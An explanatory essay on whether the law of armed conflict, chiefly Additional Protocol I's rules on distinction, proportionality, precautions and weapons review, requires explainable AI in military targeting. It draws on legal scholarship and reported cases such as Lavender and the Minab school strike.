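# Whether the law of war requires explainable AI for targeting

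## The rules on attacks and the meaning of an explanation

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Much of it concerns targeting, which covers whom and what an armed force may attack and how much care it must take first. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence and propose people or buildings to strike, and some weapons can select and attack a target by themselves. Many of these systems use neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even the developers often cannot tell why a network produced a particular result. Lawyers disagree over whether an armed force can obey the law while relying on a system that nobody can explain.

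Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, divides military AI into two kinds, while conceding that the division is crude. A decision-support system gives a human a proposed target, an estimate of civilian harm or a course of action, and the human decides. The other kind carries out its own choices once deployed. The best-known example is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two kinds differ largely in when people can ask for an explanation. An officer who receives a proposal from decision-support software can ask for reasons before the strike. Nobody reviews an autonomous weapon's choice of target before it attacks, so people can look for reasons only by studying beforehand how the weapon tends to choose, or afterwards what it hit.

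### What the treaty requires

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Six of its provisions bear on the dispute:

- Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. The parties "shall at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants", and likewise between civilian objects and military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.
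- Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule of proportionality. It bans an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Article 57(1) obliges the parties to take "constant care" in military operations to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Article 57(2)(a)(i) obliges the people planning an attack, or deciding on it, to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is a military objective, and neither civilian nor under special protection.
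- Article 57(2)(a)(iii) obliges the same people to refrain from launching an attack if they may expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.
- Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to "determine" whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this check a weapons review.

An object is a military objective under Article 52 if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A house full of rockets qualifies because of its use. If it is unclear whether a house or a school is being used to make such a contribution, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

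None of these rules on attacks and weapons contains the word "explain". The argument over AI depends on other expressions, above all "everything feasible to verify". States debated "feasible" at length when they drafted the treaty. Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the usual reading is "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. In Wolf's view, a precaution is feasible when its benefit, measured in civilians spared, outweighs military drawbacks such as delay, extra staff or danger to the attacker's own troops, though this test need not be the same as the one for proportionality. Feasibility also varies with the moment and the attacker. Algeria, in a declaration reproduced in the treaty database of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), tied the word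 to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. On that reading, an attacker with a working explanation tool available may have to do more than an attacker without one.

The words "may be expected" and "anticipated" make the lawfulness of an attack depend on what people could foresee beforehand, regardless of its actual effects. The treaty does not specify what that expectation must be based on. A commander could base it on a system's past record, the reasons behind a particular output, or evidence unrelated to the system. Similarly, "determine" requires the state to reach a conclusion about the weapon, but Article 36 does not prescribe a method for reaching it.

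Buchan counts more than 170 states as parties to the treaty, but the United States and Israel are not among them. Customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, fills much of this gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, set out to record customary law because a treaty rule may not apply in a conflict if a state never joined the treaty (ICRC, 1995). *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) presented the finished work, which lists distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack as customary rules. Wolf is slightly more guarded, calling the duty to verify targets "likely" customary in both wars between states and civil wars. The main rules on attacks therefore bind the United States and Israel too, even if they dispute some details of wording and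 scope. States and scholars disagree, however, over whether Article 36 has become custom.

### Four kinds of knowledge about one system

Suppose a system scans satellite images and radio traffic from a town and marks one building as a weapons store. An officer might know how often the system is right, what it is likely to do in this town, how it works, or why it marked this building. People easily confuse these kinds of knowledge, partly because their vocabularies differ. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises a United Nations webinar at which panellists complained that engineers, lawyers and diplomats use words such as "reliability" and "predictability" in different senses.

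Reliability is the easiest to measure. According to Richard, engineers usually define it as a measurable property of a system under specified conditions. A common measure is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on a set of test cases, but this figure can mislead. For example, if a town has 1,000 buildings, 20 of which hold weapons, and a system sorts 95 per cent of each group correctly, it marks 19 of the 20 weapons stores and 49 of the 980 other buildings. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, but only 19 of the 68 buildings it marks, about 28 per cent, hold weapons. The other 49 are false positives, civilian objects that the system marks as lawful targets.

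Predictability is how far people can foresee a system's behaviour in given conditions. If engineers tested the system in desert villages and the army now uses it in a port full of warehouses, the test score may be a poor guide to what it will do there. For this reason, one of Richard's panellists warned against treating accuracy and predictability as interchangeable. Predictability covers all the circumstances in which people expect to use a weapon, including those missing from the test set.

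Understandability is how far a given person can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does, so it depends on the person as much as on the machine. An engineer may know that the system weighs vehicle movements, heat and radio signals, and how its developers trained it, while the officer reading its output knows none of this. *Mystery Machines* announced a 2020 report on understandability and predictability by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

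An explanation is narrower, an account given to a person of why the system produced a particular output. For example, the system marked this building because lorries arrived on four nights running and a known militia radio transmitted from the yard. A system is explainable if it can supply such accounts. Some systems can do so by design. A decision tree sorts cases through a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, leaving a path that anyone can read back. With a neural network, engineers usually have to add a tool. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes one method, which is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the network's outputs and then read the simpler model instead. The resulting explanation is an approximation, so it may give the lorries as the reason when the network in fact responded to the shape of the roof.

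In practice, a user can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A system with an excellent record in this town may give no reasons for its marks. A system that gives a clear and truthful reason for every mark, such as lorries arriving at night, may still be wrong half the time because those lorries often belong to bakeries.

The bakery example also shows that an explanation's usefulness depends on which step it covers. Wolf breaks the use of decision-support systems into stages. People first settle which class of objects they may lawfully attack, here enemy weapons stores. They then choose a method for sorting buildings and the features to sort by, such as night-time deliveries. The system sorts the buildings, a human confirms or rejects the result, and someone finds the right building on the ground. Mistakes can enter at every stage. A truthful explanation would help an officer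 catch a badly chosen feature, but it wouldn't stop a crew from hitting the building next door. Wolf cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, in which the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building. Wolf argues that the duty to verify extends to all of these stages, because careful work at one would be worthless if sloppy work at another could lawfully undo it.

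### Who needs an explanation, and what stands in the way

Different people need different explanations of why an AI system marked a particular target. Britain's official definition of understanding, reproduced in *The UK's AI Principles*, requires "relevant individuals" to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, at a level that depends on their role.

The designer wants to know which features drive the system's errors, to repair them. The weapons reviewer, who may see the system years before any attack, has no particular building to ask about and needs a general account of how the system behaves and where it fails. Buchan holds that reviewers need not be technologists but must have a "good grasp" of the weapon, including its training and test results. An intelligence analyst wants to know which images and signals lay behind the mark, to check them against other sources. The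 commander has less time and needs to know whether the evidence is good enough to attack this building now, with these people nearby. An investigator comes after the strike and has to reconstruct what the system produced and what the humans knew. The investigator may rely less on an explanation than on what Richard's panellists called traceability, an audit trail back through the data, the model and its training. Marijan also distinguishes internal transparency, which serves a military's own operators, from external transparency, which serves outsiders and which armed forces offer far less readily.

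In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, borrows from computer science three reasons an explanation may be missing: deliberate concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how a model works and how people think. Under concealment, an outside investigator without clearance may learn nothing about the system that marked the building, although its operators could describe it. Training or a better display may cure technical illiteracy. Mismatch remains even when the right person has full access and every relevant skill, because a neural network may reach its output through millions of arithmetical steps, none of which corresponds to a thought such as "this is a rocket crate".

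Only the mismatch makes a system opaque in the strict sense, or a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Writers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Sullivan quotes a scholar who holds that such models stay unintelligible however much mathematics or computer science a person knows. Buchan makes the weaker claim that developers "cannot always explain" why the systems act as they do. The weaker claim is the safer premise for a legal argument because it leaves open the possibility that some outputs of some systems will have explanations good enough to use.

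### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the law of war requires explainable AI comes in three strengths, and each needs different evidence.

The wording of Additional Protocol I does not support the strongest version of the claim, that the law expressly requires explanations. An express duty would need a new treaty, or a practice general enough among states, and clearly enough accepted as law, to count as custom.

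A stronger argument is that the law implicitly requires explanations because attackers cannot do what it plainly requires without them. Sullivan's Lieber Institute essay argues roughly this, treating explainability as "embedded within" distinction, proportionality and precautions. But attackers can sometimes comply without an explanation. If a drone crew watches men carry rockets into a building that software has marked as a target, the commander has verified the target without learning why the software marked it. Defenders of an implied duty have to show either that such independent checks are not enough, or that they are so often missing when armed forces use AI that the duty arises anyway.

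In the weakest version, explanations are one useful means among several, including testing, a second source of intelligence, and limits on where and when a force may use the system. Queguiner, in an inventory of the precautions under Article 57, describes the list as non-exhaustive, so it could include a precaution that the drafters could not have foreseen in 1977. Even this version has some legal force, because an attacker must do everything feasible. An attacker who has a quick and trustworthy explanation tool, and knows that it catches false positives, may be obliged to use it before striking the building. That would not mean that every system used for targeting must have one.

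## Whether a commander needs reasons to judge a target

In the 2024 essay for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan bases the case for an implied duty to use explainable systems on three premises. The first is that the rules on attacks require a human being's reasonable judgement. The second is that a person can judge a recommended target only by knowing the facts behind the recommendation and how much each counted. The third is that opaque systems do not show either. If all three are true, a commander who relies on an opaque system cannot do what the rules require, and the duty is already in the law.

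Sullivan more cautiously calls it "difficult", rather than impossible, to judge or verify a target without this knowledge. An opaque system also does not necessarily withhold both the facts and the weight given to each. A neural network does not show how it weighed its inputs, but those inputs may be ordinary intelligence, such as photographs and intercepted calls, which an analyst can examine. Whether examining them is enough depends on which rule the commander is applying.

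### Whether the judgement has to be human

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that Article 57 requires human judgement. Jensen reads the article as requiring an analysis of whether the target is military, whether the harm would be excessive and whether the attack should stop. On this reading, nothing in the text prevents a machine from doing the analysis if it can do so well enough. Jensen accepted that machines then lacked human-like judgement, but treated this as a technical limit that engineers might overcome. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, made a similar argument in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes. Ney said that human control can be a useful means of applying the law's principles but should not be "an end in itself". Greece and Germany, however, hold that the law does require some human control over the choice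 of targets. Jensen infers from these differing views that states have not yet agreed on any such rule.

The ICRC reads the same provisions differently. In a passage Jensen quotes, it says the rules require the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks to make context-specific judgements, so AI must be designed and used in ways that leave them able to do so. Article 57(2)(a) gives this reading some support because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that even the Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the law's obligations on persons, not weapons.

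Jensen agrees that people carry the duty, and uses this to answer the charge that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable. Commanders who send such a weapon into battle remain responsible, as do the people who develop, review and approve it. But they need a reason to believe that the weapon will carry out the analysis correctly, which Jensen thinks comes mainly from the weapons review. So even if Jensen is right, somebody still has to know something about the system, although they may learn it long before the attack, and it may be more about how well the system performs than about its reasons.

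The argument is also weaker when applied to decision-support software, where the armed force has chosen to keep a human decision. If the force relies on an officer's approval to catch unlawful targets, an officer who has no way to assess a target cannot provide that check. The force could instead claim that the software meets the legal standard by itself, but it would then have to prove that.

### Civilians who take part in fighting

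Sullivan thinks AI has most to offer on distinction, and for many targets the lack of reasons does little harm. An enemy tank is a lawful target because of what it is. A commander who knows that a system rarely mistakes lorries for tanks in the local terrain, and who can look at the image, has most of the information needed to judge the target.

Civilians who join in the fighting are much harder to judge. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I removes their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and no treaty defines direct participation. Sullivan quotes a US naval handbook that tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available at the time.

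Suppose software gives a man digging beside a road at night a 92 per cent chance of being a fighter. He may be burying a mine or clearing a drain. An officer cannot tell from the score which he is doing, or whether the score is based on his actions tonight or on who he phoned last month. This matters legally because a civilian who helped lay a mine last month but is now clearing a drain is not taking a direct part in hostilities. An officer who approves the strike on the score alone has determined nothing about the man's conduct, so Sullivan is right about this kind of target.

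But the officer lacks facts about the man. Drone footage of him lowering a mine into the hole would supply them, regardless of what the network had responded to. An accurate explanation of how the network worked would not supply them if it mentioned only his telephone habits. The law therefore gives the officer a reason to demand an explanation from the software mainly when there is no other way to get the facts. Salmanowitz made a similarly limited claim, that explanations would help testers find the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants but would not improve that ability.

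### Estimating harm and weighing it

Proportionality requires estimating how many civilians an attack will kill or injure and deciding whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Discussions of AI often treat these two tasks as one.

The estimate is a forecast, and an armed force can compare its forecasts with what later happened. Sullivan accepts that AI may produce such forecasts with "impressive accuracy". The commander still needs to know the main assumptions, because an estimate of two deaths from a strike beside a market is useless if it was calculated for a closed market and the market is open. But an operator can find such an assumption in a list of inputs without understanding how the network works.

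A commander must weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but the two have no common unit. The advantage also changes with the plan. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the day before an offensive and almost nothing a week later. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, and Canada's position that a commander must have an honest and reasonable expectation of what the attack will contribute.

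Some legal scholars treat the proportionality judgement as a form of human reasoning that software cannot reproduce. A trained model assesses a new attack by its resemblance to past data, whereas the rule requires a judgement about the particular attack in its circumstances. The usual legal standard is the reasonable military commander, a person with training, experience and some understanding of what a death means. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, adds that, in practice, a system would need precisely labelled examples to learn which attacks are proportionate. But the law's terms are vague, partly so that commanders can use their judgement and answer for it later. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) similarly criticises the large language models now used for targeting, which developers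 optimise for fluency and pattern completion, not legal reasoning.

Other writers think the law's reliance on a human commander is a historical accident. Masahiro Kurosaki, on whom Jensen relies, argues that the proportionality rule developed around the reasonable commander but is not intrinsically tied to one. Salmanowitz reports a proposal that operators set ceilings on civilian harm in advance for particular kinds of target. However, a person who sets a ceiling is still weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the ceiling is valid only while the advantage remains what that person assumed. Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, expects AI to make the indeterminate parts of targeting law more objective, but this argument is about how the law is likely to evolve, not whether a commander may hand over the weighing today.

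If a human must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, a commander cannot leave that judgment to software, even if the software's output comes with an explanation. If a program rated twelve deaths acceptable and clearly explained why, the commander could use its estimate of the deaths but would still have to decide whether they were acceptable.

If the law does permit delegation, Sullivan's demand for reasons is strongest when software weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Investigators can count the dead and compare the total with the estimate, but no later observation will show whether the harm was "excessive". A force therefore cannot build a record of correct answers, as it can for recognising tanks. Without reasons, it would have little basis for judging how well the software weighs the two.

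### Verifying a target that software proposed

Sullivan argues that commanders can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. One objection is that people in armed forces routinely act on information they cannot examine. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot flies to a target through bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target, has not gathered the intelligence and has done no legal analysis. The pilot trusts the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and nobody thinks this makes the attack unlawful.

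The example shows only that some of the people involved can do without the reasons. In Ekelhof's scenario, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed the target before the pilot took off. With an opaque system, there may be only a score that no one in the chain can explain. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. Trusting a colleague's evaluation is compatible with that duty, as long as someone has evaluated the information.

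Wolf spells out what evaluation requires at each of the stages to which the duty to verify extends:

- **Legal qualification.** Wolf finds little sign that states use AI to decide which classes of target are lawful, so the ordinary legal checks apply.
- **Choice of method.** If human analysts would wrongly mark fewer civilians than an operator working with software, the force has to consider using the slower analysts. Wolf stresses that software need not be the worse of the two.
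- **Choice of features.** The force has to find out how often its chosen signs point to civilians, and look for better ones.
- **Classification.** How many of the software's mistakes an operator catches depends on training, workload and time.
- **Identification and location.** The force has to make sure that the person or building it has found is the one on its list. A telephone may have changed hands.

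Opacity causes the most trouble when it hides which features a system uses. Some features are the facts that make a target lawful, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others are proxies, which only tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a proxy, and usually an excellent one. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a system may combine many weak proxies into a single score.

Wolf illustrates this with *+972 Magazine*'s April 2024 report on a system called Lavender, without accepting the report as fact. According to the magazine, the Israeli military used Lavender to rate most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The reported signs included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing telephones every few months and moving house often. The magazine's sources said that operators checked only that a person was male before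 adding the person to the target list. The Israeli military disputed this account and replied that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which it said people verify targets just as they would without such software.

The disagreement matters for any duty to explain. If the military is right, a high rating led to an inquiry, and as long as that inquiry was sound, it hardly matters why the software gave the rating. If the magazine is right, the rating practically settled the question, and someone could die because of a pattern that no human had assessed.

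Wolf then works through an example of choosing a threshold. A person who shows every sign on the list is a fighter with 99 per cent probability, but only half of all fighters show every sign. In a group of 1,000 fighters, the system would find 500 and wrongly mark about five civilians. A commander who finds it unacceptable to miss the other 500 may lower the threshold to 90 per cent of the signs. Wolf gives no results for the lower threshold, but if the system found 800 fighters and nine in ten of its marks were correct, it would wrongly mark about 89 civilians. Lowering the threshold would then add 300 fighters and about 84 civilians to the people marked.

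Whoever sets that bar needs to know the system's error rates. An explanation of why the system marked one particular man would not help a commander set it responsibly, and could not make up for not knowing the rates. Wolf therefore treats measuring the false-positive rate as the first precaution, and warns that using a system with an extremely high rate that operators do not correct may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

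The operator who reviews a single name, by contrast, might seem to need the explanation that Sullivan wants. Wolf doubts that the operator can get it, because a composite score may draw on so many features, and so much underlying data, that nobody could fully retrace how it was produced in the time that military operations usually allow. Wolf suggests two substitutes. The operator could do a plausibility check, looking at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and asking whether the result looks right, or could use evidence that the system has not already used.

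The second method, checking against new evidence, seems more promising. Lavender's reported check of a target's sex added some new evidence, but it could not identify civilian men wrongly marked as targets. Footage of how a person spends the day might identify many of them. The plausibility check is weaker, and Wolf compares it to gut feeling. Its success also depends partly on how understandable the system is, so explanations still matter. An operator who can see that a high score rests mostly on frequent changes of address can ask whether the man is a fighter or has lost his home.

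Knowing the software's reasons also helps an officer decide when to recheck a target, and separate evidence does not wholly replace that help. The duty of constant care continues until the attack, which Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend if the target turns out not to be military. An officer who knows that software marked a building because of the vehicles in its yard will know to look again when the vehicles leave.

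### What "feasible" leaves of the duty

Under Wolf's test of feasibility, an attacker must obtain even a useful explanation only if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Wolf compares two systems whose errors a precaution would halve. If two in ten of the people a system marks are civilians, the precaution takes 100 civilians off a list of 1,000. If one in 100 are civilians, it takes off five. By the same reasoning, the duty to use an explanation tool is strong for a poor system and weak for a very good one. This assumes that the tool helps people catch errors, which experiments have to show.

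Armed forces are most likely to object that asking for reasons would slow them down. Sullivan cites Israeli officials who credited another system, the Gospel, with raising the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Reports of the number of targets in the first four days of the US campaign against Iran in 2026 range from nearly 2,000 to about 5,000, and the higher figure is more than 50 an hour. At that pace, an officer may truthfully say there was no time to ask for reasons.

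Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if high speed becomes normal, lawyers may come to judge what is feasible, and what a reasonable commander would do, against conditions that the software itself created. In their view, the pauses that commanders regard as inefficiency give people time to verify and doubt. Feasibility remains a limit, since delay can get soldiers killed or let a target escape, but their argument is a reason to ask whether the enemy imposed the hurry or the attacker chose it.

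The campaign's most notorious strike hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the two were separated sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as part of the base, and officers reportedly prepared the strike from that entry without checking it against current images.

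AI's role in the error at Minab remains unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports decisions, to identify priority targets in the campaign. Officials initially thought it unlikely that AI had caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that investigators in an internal Pentagon review had found overreliance on AI among the causes (cited in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). It also reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

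If Maven did recommend the school, an explanation might have achieved nothing. "The database lists this building as part of a naval base" would have accurately explained the output without revealing that the building was a school. The officers needed to know the age of the entry and see a recent photograph. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* likewise locates the likely breach in the old data and the apparent lack of any check against other sources. Natali Gbele, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), gives opacity more weight, because users who cannot see how a system reached a classification will find it harder to test. But Gbele derives a duty to assess the reliability of the system as well as the target, and a force could do much of that by testing the system and auditing its data.

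The need for speed also does not look like a strong defense in the Minab case. According to the legal analysis in Just Security, it is hard to see how a force did everything feasible when it used data years out of date to attack a fixed building that anyone could inspect in public satellite images.

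## Whether predictable performance is enough

A recent photograph could have saved the school at Minab, regardless of how well the officers understood their software. More generally, people who know how a system behaves in a given place, and where it goes wrong, may be able to obey the law without learning why it produced a particular output. The treaty's focus on foreseeable effects gives this view some support. But people may be unable to foresee how a system will behave somewhere new unless they understand something about how it works.

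### How far people can foresee a system's behaviour

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 UNIDIR report by Arthur Holland Michel, covers both predictability and intelligibility. According to the abstract of UNIDIR (2021), AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, quotes the report's example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, its operators cannot say in advance exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will meet underground. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and that what matters is whether people can predict the response to a given situation. That seems right, but an attacker also needs a fair idea of which situations will arise. A commander who knows that an armed drone fires at anyone carrying a rifle may still be unable to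 judge the attack without knowing whether only fighters carry rifles in those tunnels.

Holland Michel's report examines predictability and understandability before, during and after use. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of UNIDIR's work, says that human control depends on an appropriate degree of both. After an attack, investigators have to understand why the system behaved as it did and consider whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. A good track record is therefore more useful before an attack than after one that went wrong, because knowing that a system errs one time in fifty does not explain why it erred this time.

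It remains unclear what level of predictability and understandability is "appropriate". When UNIDIR launched its report, it acknowledged that it was unclear what role these two qualities play in complying with existing law, or how to measure a threshold. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists the report's recommendations, which include studying what determines the appropriate level and developing standard metrics. A year later, UNIDIR (2021) held an event where the meaning of "appropriate" or "sufficient" was still in question. Progress has been slow partly because, as Spazian and colleagues note, neither quality is static or universally measurable, and both vary with the user and the surroundings. A fixed legal minimum of understandability is hard to find in a treaty when specialists cannot yet say how to measure it.

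The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has been more specific about what users need to know. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on states' proposals and a workshop of 27 legal experts. They report a common reading on which the rules on attacks imply that the user of an autonomous weapon can reasonably foresee its effects. Workshop participants thought the user should know:

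- which categories of people or objects the weapon could attack in its period and area of operation;
- what will influence whether and when it attacks;
- which features of the surroundings could affect how it functions;
- how and when the user can interact with it;
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful;
- the risk of errors, malfunctions and misidentified targets.

None of these explains a particular output, which fits the view that predictable performance is enough. But a user who knows what influences the weapon's attacks already understands, in general terms, something of how it works. Still, several participants argued that neither law nor practice could require users to have deep knowledge of the programming. Bruun and colleagues say users arguably need some technical knowledge, and report a suggestion that they need more for algorithms that recommend actions than for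 those that describe the past.

States also disagree about how sure the user must be. They accept that the law does not demand absolute certainty, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Some want the user to be "reasonably certain" of the effects, while the United States refers to a good-faith assessment of the available information. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I is stricter, and tells commanders who have even slight doubt about a target to get more information. Read literally, this would apply to every output of a system with a known error rate, because each carries some doubt. But the extra information could come from a patrol or a camera, not only from the software.

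### Limits in place of explanations

According to ICRC (2021), the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The ICRC considers this dangerous because the weapon's effects are hard to anticipate and limit. An armed force can make those effects easier to anticipate and limit by restricting what the weapon may do, without learning anything more about the software.

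Many of the limits that states and experts proposed to Bruun and colleagues work this way. Some restrict the weapon's use, for instance by limiting how long it may search for targets. Others confine it to uncluttered areas, such as the open sea or thinly populated country. A human supervisor who can override the weapon also helps, but only if the supervisor has time to notice a mistake. The type of target matters too. A commander can settle a tank's status in advance because it is a military objective by nature and will remain one, whereas a van that a militia uses to move rockets may be carrying civilian goods a few hours later.

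If a weapon searches for tanks over empty desert for twenty minutes, its commander can foresee the effects quite well from test results and a survey of the area. The commander would have to guess if the same weapon searched for militia vans in a city for a week. Limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use are therefore a real alternative to explanations, although states have not agreed on which of these limits the law already requires.

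They also exclude many of the places where armed forces most want AI. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) argues that programmers cannot write rules in advance for everything that might happen in a crowded, hostile city. Developers therefore turn to machine learning, often choosing models that perform better but are harder to understand. The paper, which is mainly about physical weapons rather than decision-support software, asks whether the law permits this trade-off.

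### What a fully opaque system would prevent

Kwik and Van Engers find no express ban on opaque AI, but they argue that a fully opaque weapon would make it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for states to fulfil legal duties that apply before, during and after an attack.

A state developing a weapon must ensure that it is not indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Testers can measure how widely a rocket's shots scatter. They can also measure an AI system's error rate, but they cannot list every scene the system might encounter. Kwik and Van Engers compare explanations to the working that students show in an exam, which reveals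 whether they have understood the subject.

The best reason to doubt that test scores are enough is that a network can pass its tests by relying on features that are absent elsewhere. Suppose it has learned to recognise rocket launchers partly by the sand around them. It could pass every test in the desert and yet might fail at a port. With an accurate account of the features it relies on, testers could spot the fault before the army took it there. More varied testing might also uncover the fault, but only if someone thought to test away from sand. Neither method guarantees reliability, and Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law does not require perfect accuracy. They urge states to consider what numerical standard of reliability would be acceptable.

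Kwik and Van Engers ask much less of the commander who uses the weapon, and less than Sullivan does. A commander with lives at stake has no time to trace an algorithm's steps, and they think expecting this would probably be unreasonable. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand, including how the enemy might try to fool it. That understanding depends on designers finding the weapon's weaknesses and telling commanders about them. Kwik and Van Engers cite a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An inquiry found that a main cause was too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses during design, so its operators did not know about faults they might have guarded against.

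After a violation, the state has two further duties. It must suppress violations, which includes investigating them and preventing a repetition, and it must prosecute people for grave breaches, the most serious violations. If investigators learn that a certain enemy trick made a weapon fire on civilians, they can correct every weapon that runs the same software. Without an explanation, they may not know what to correct. But Kwik and Van Engers themselves mention that the state could withdraw the weapon instead. That would prevent a repetition even if the cause remained unknown, so opacity makes the duty to suppress violations harder to meet, but not impossible.

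Prosecution is harder, because criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent. Kwik and Van Engers discuss the US case *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader's software placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court inferred intent largely from testimony that the trader had asked programmers for that function. One commentator doubts that the court would have convicted if the trader had merely told the software to maximise profit and it had learned the tactic by itself. A commander might similarly say that nobody could have foreseen an opaque weapon's attack on civilians. Kwik and Van Engers fear that opacity would protect people by keeping them ignorant.

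The fear is reasonable, but it does not show that the law already requires explanations. A state has a duty to prosecute only if there was a crime, so it has not broken that duty if nobody had the necessary knowledge or intent, even if the result is unsatisfactory. An explanation of the machine would also not prove what the commander knew. A court would look at test reports and warnings for that. Not knowing how the machine works may not be a good excuse either. Spazian and colleagues point out that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, which may be a reason to anticipate harm even when nobody can say how or when it will happen. According to Bruun and colleagues, states seem to agree that an unintended incident is lawful only if the attacker took enough care, but they have not settled how much is enough.

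The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, also wants more scrutiny of such weapons. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* says that "establishing a legal requirement" for explicability would, among other things, provide a basis for legal judgements after an attack. This wording implies that no such requirement exists yet.

Kwik and Van Engers vary in how firmly they state their conclusion. Early in the article they call fully opaque systems inconsistent with states' obligations. In their closing remarks they write first that "an argument could be made" to that effect, and then that pursuing performance alone and giving up all interpretability would clearly break the law. The cautious wording fits their evidence better. Even the firm wording would not apply to many imperfectly understood systems, because opacity comes in degrees and a model that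 lets engineers roughly rank what influenced it is not fully opaque.

### Soldiers, handlers and dogs

Wood, a philosopher, agrees that explanations help the engineers who design and repair AI, but doubts that they do much for the people who fight with it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows fixed rules, and its users need to know when it works and when it doesn't. An AI's opacity may be harmless in some settings, such as a dogfight between jets, where few civilians could be confused with the enemy. And if a weapon operates with no human watching, nobody can read an explanation during the attack.

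For systems that people do supervise, Wood argues that a short explanation leaves out factors that may have caused an error, while a full one takes too long to read in combat. Explanations can also mislead. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a classifier processed a photograph of a dog. One heat map showed which parts of the picture supported the answer "Siberian husky", and a second map, for "transverse flute", looked almost the same. An operator who saw only one of the maps would have learned which parts of the picture the classifier used, but not whether its answer was right.

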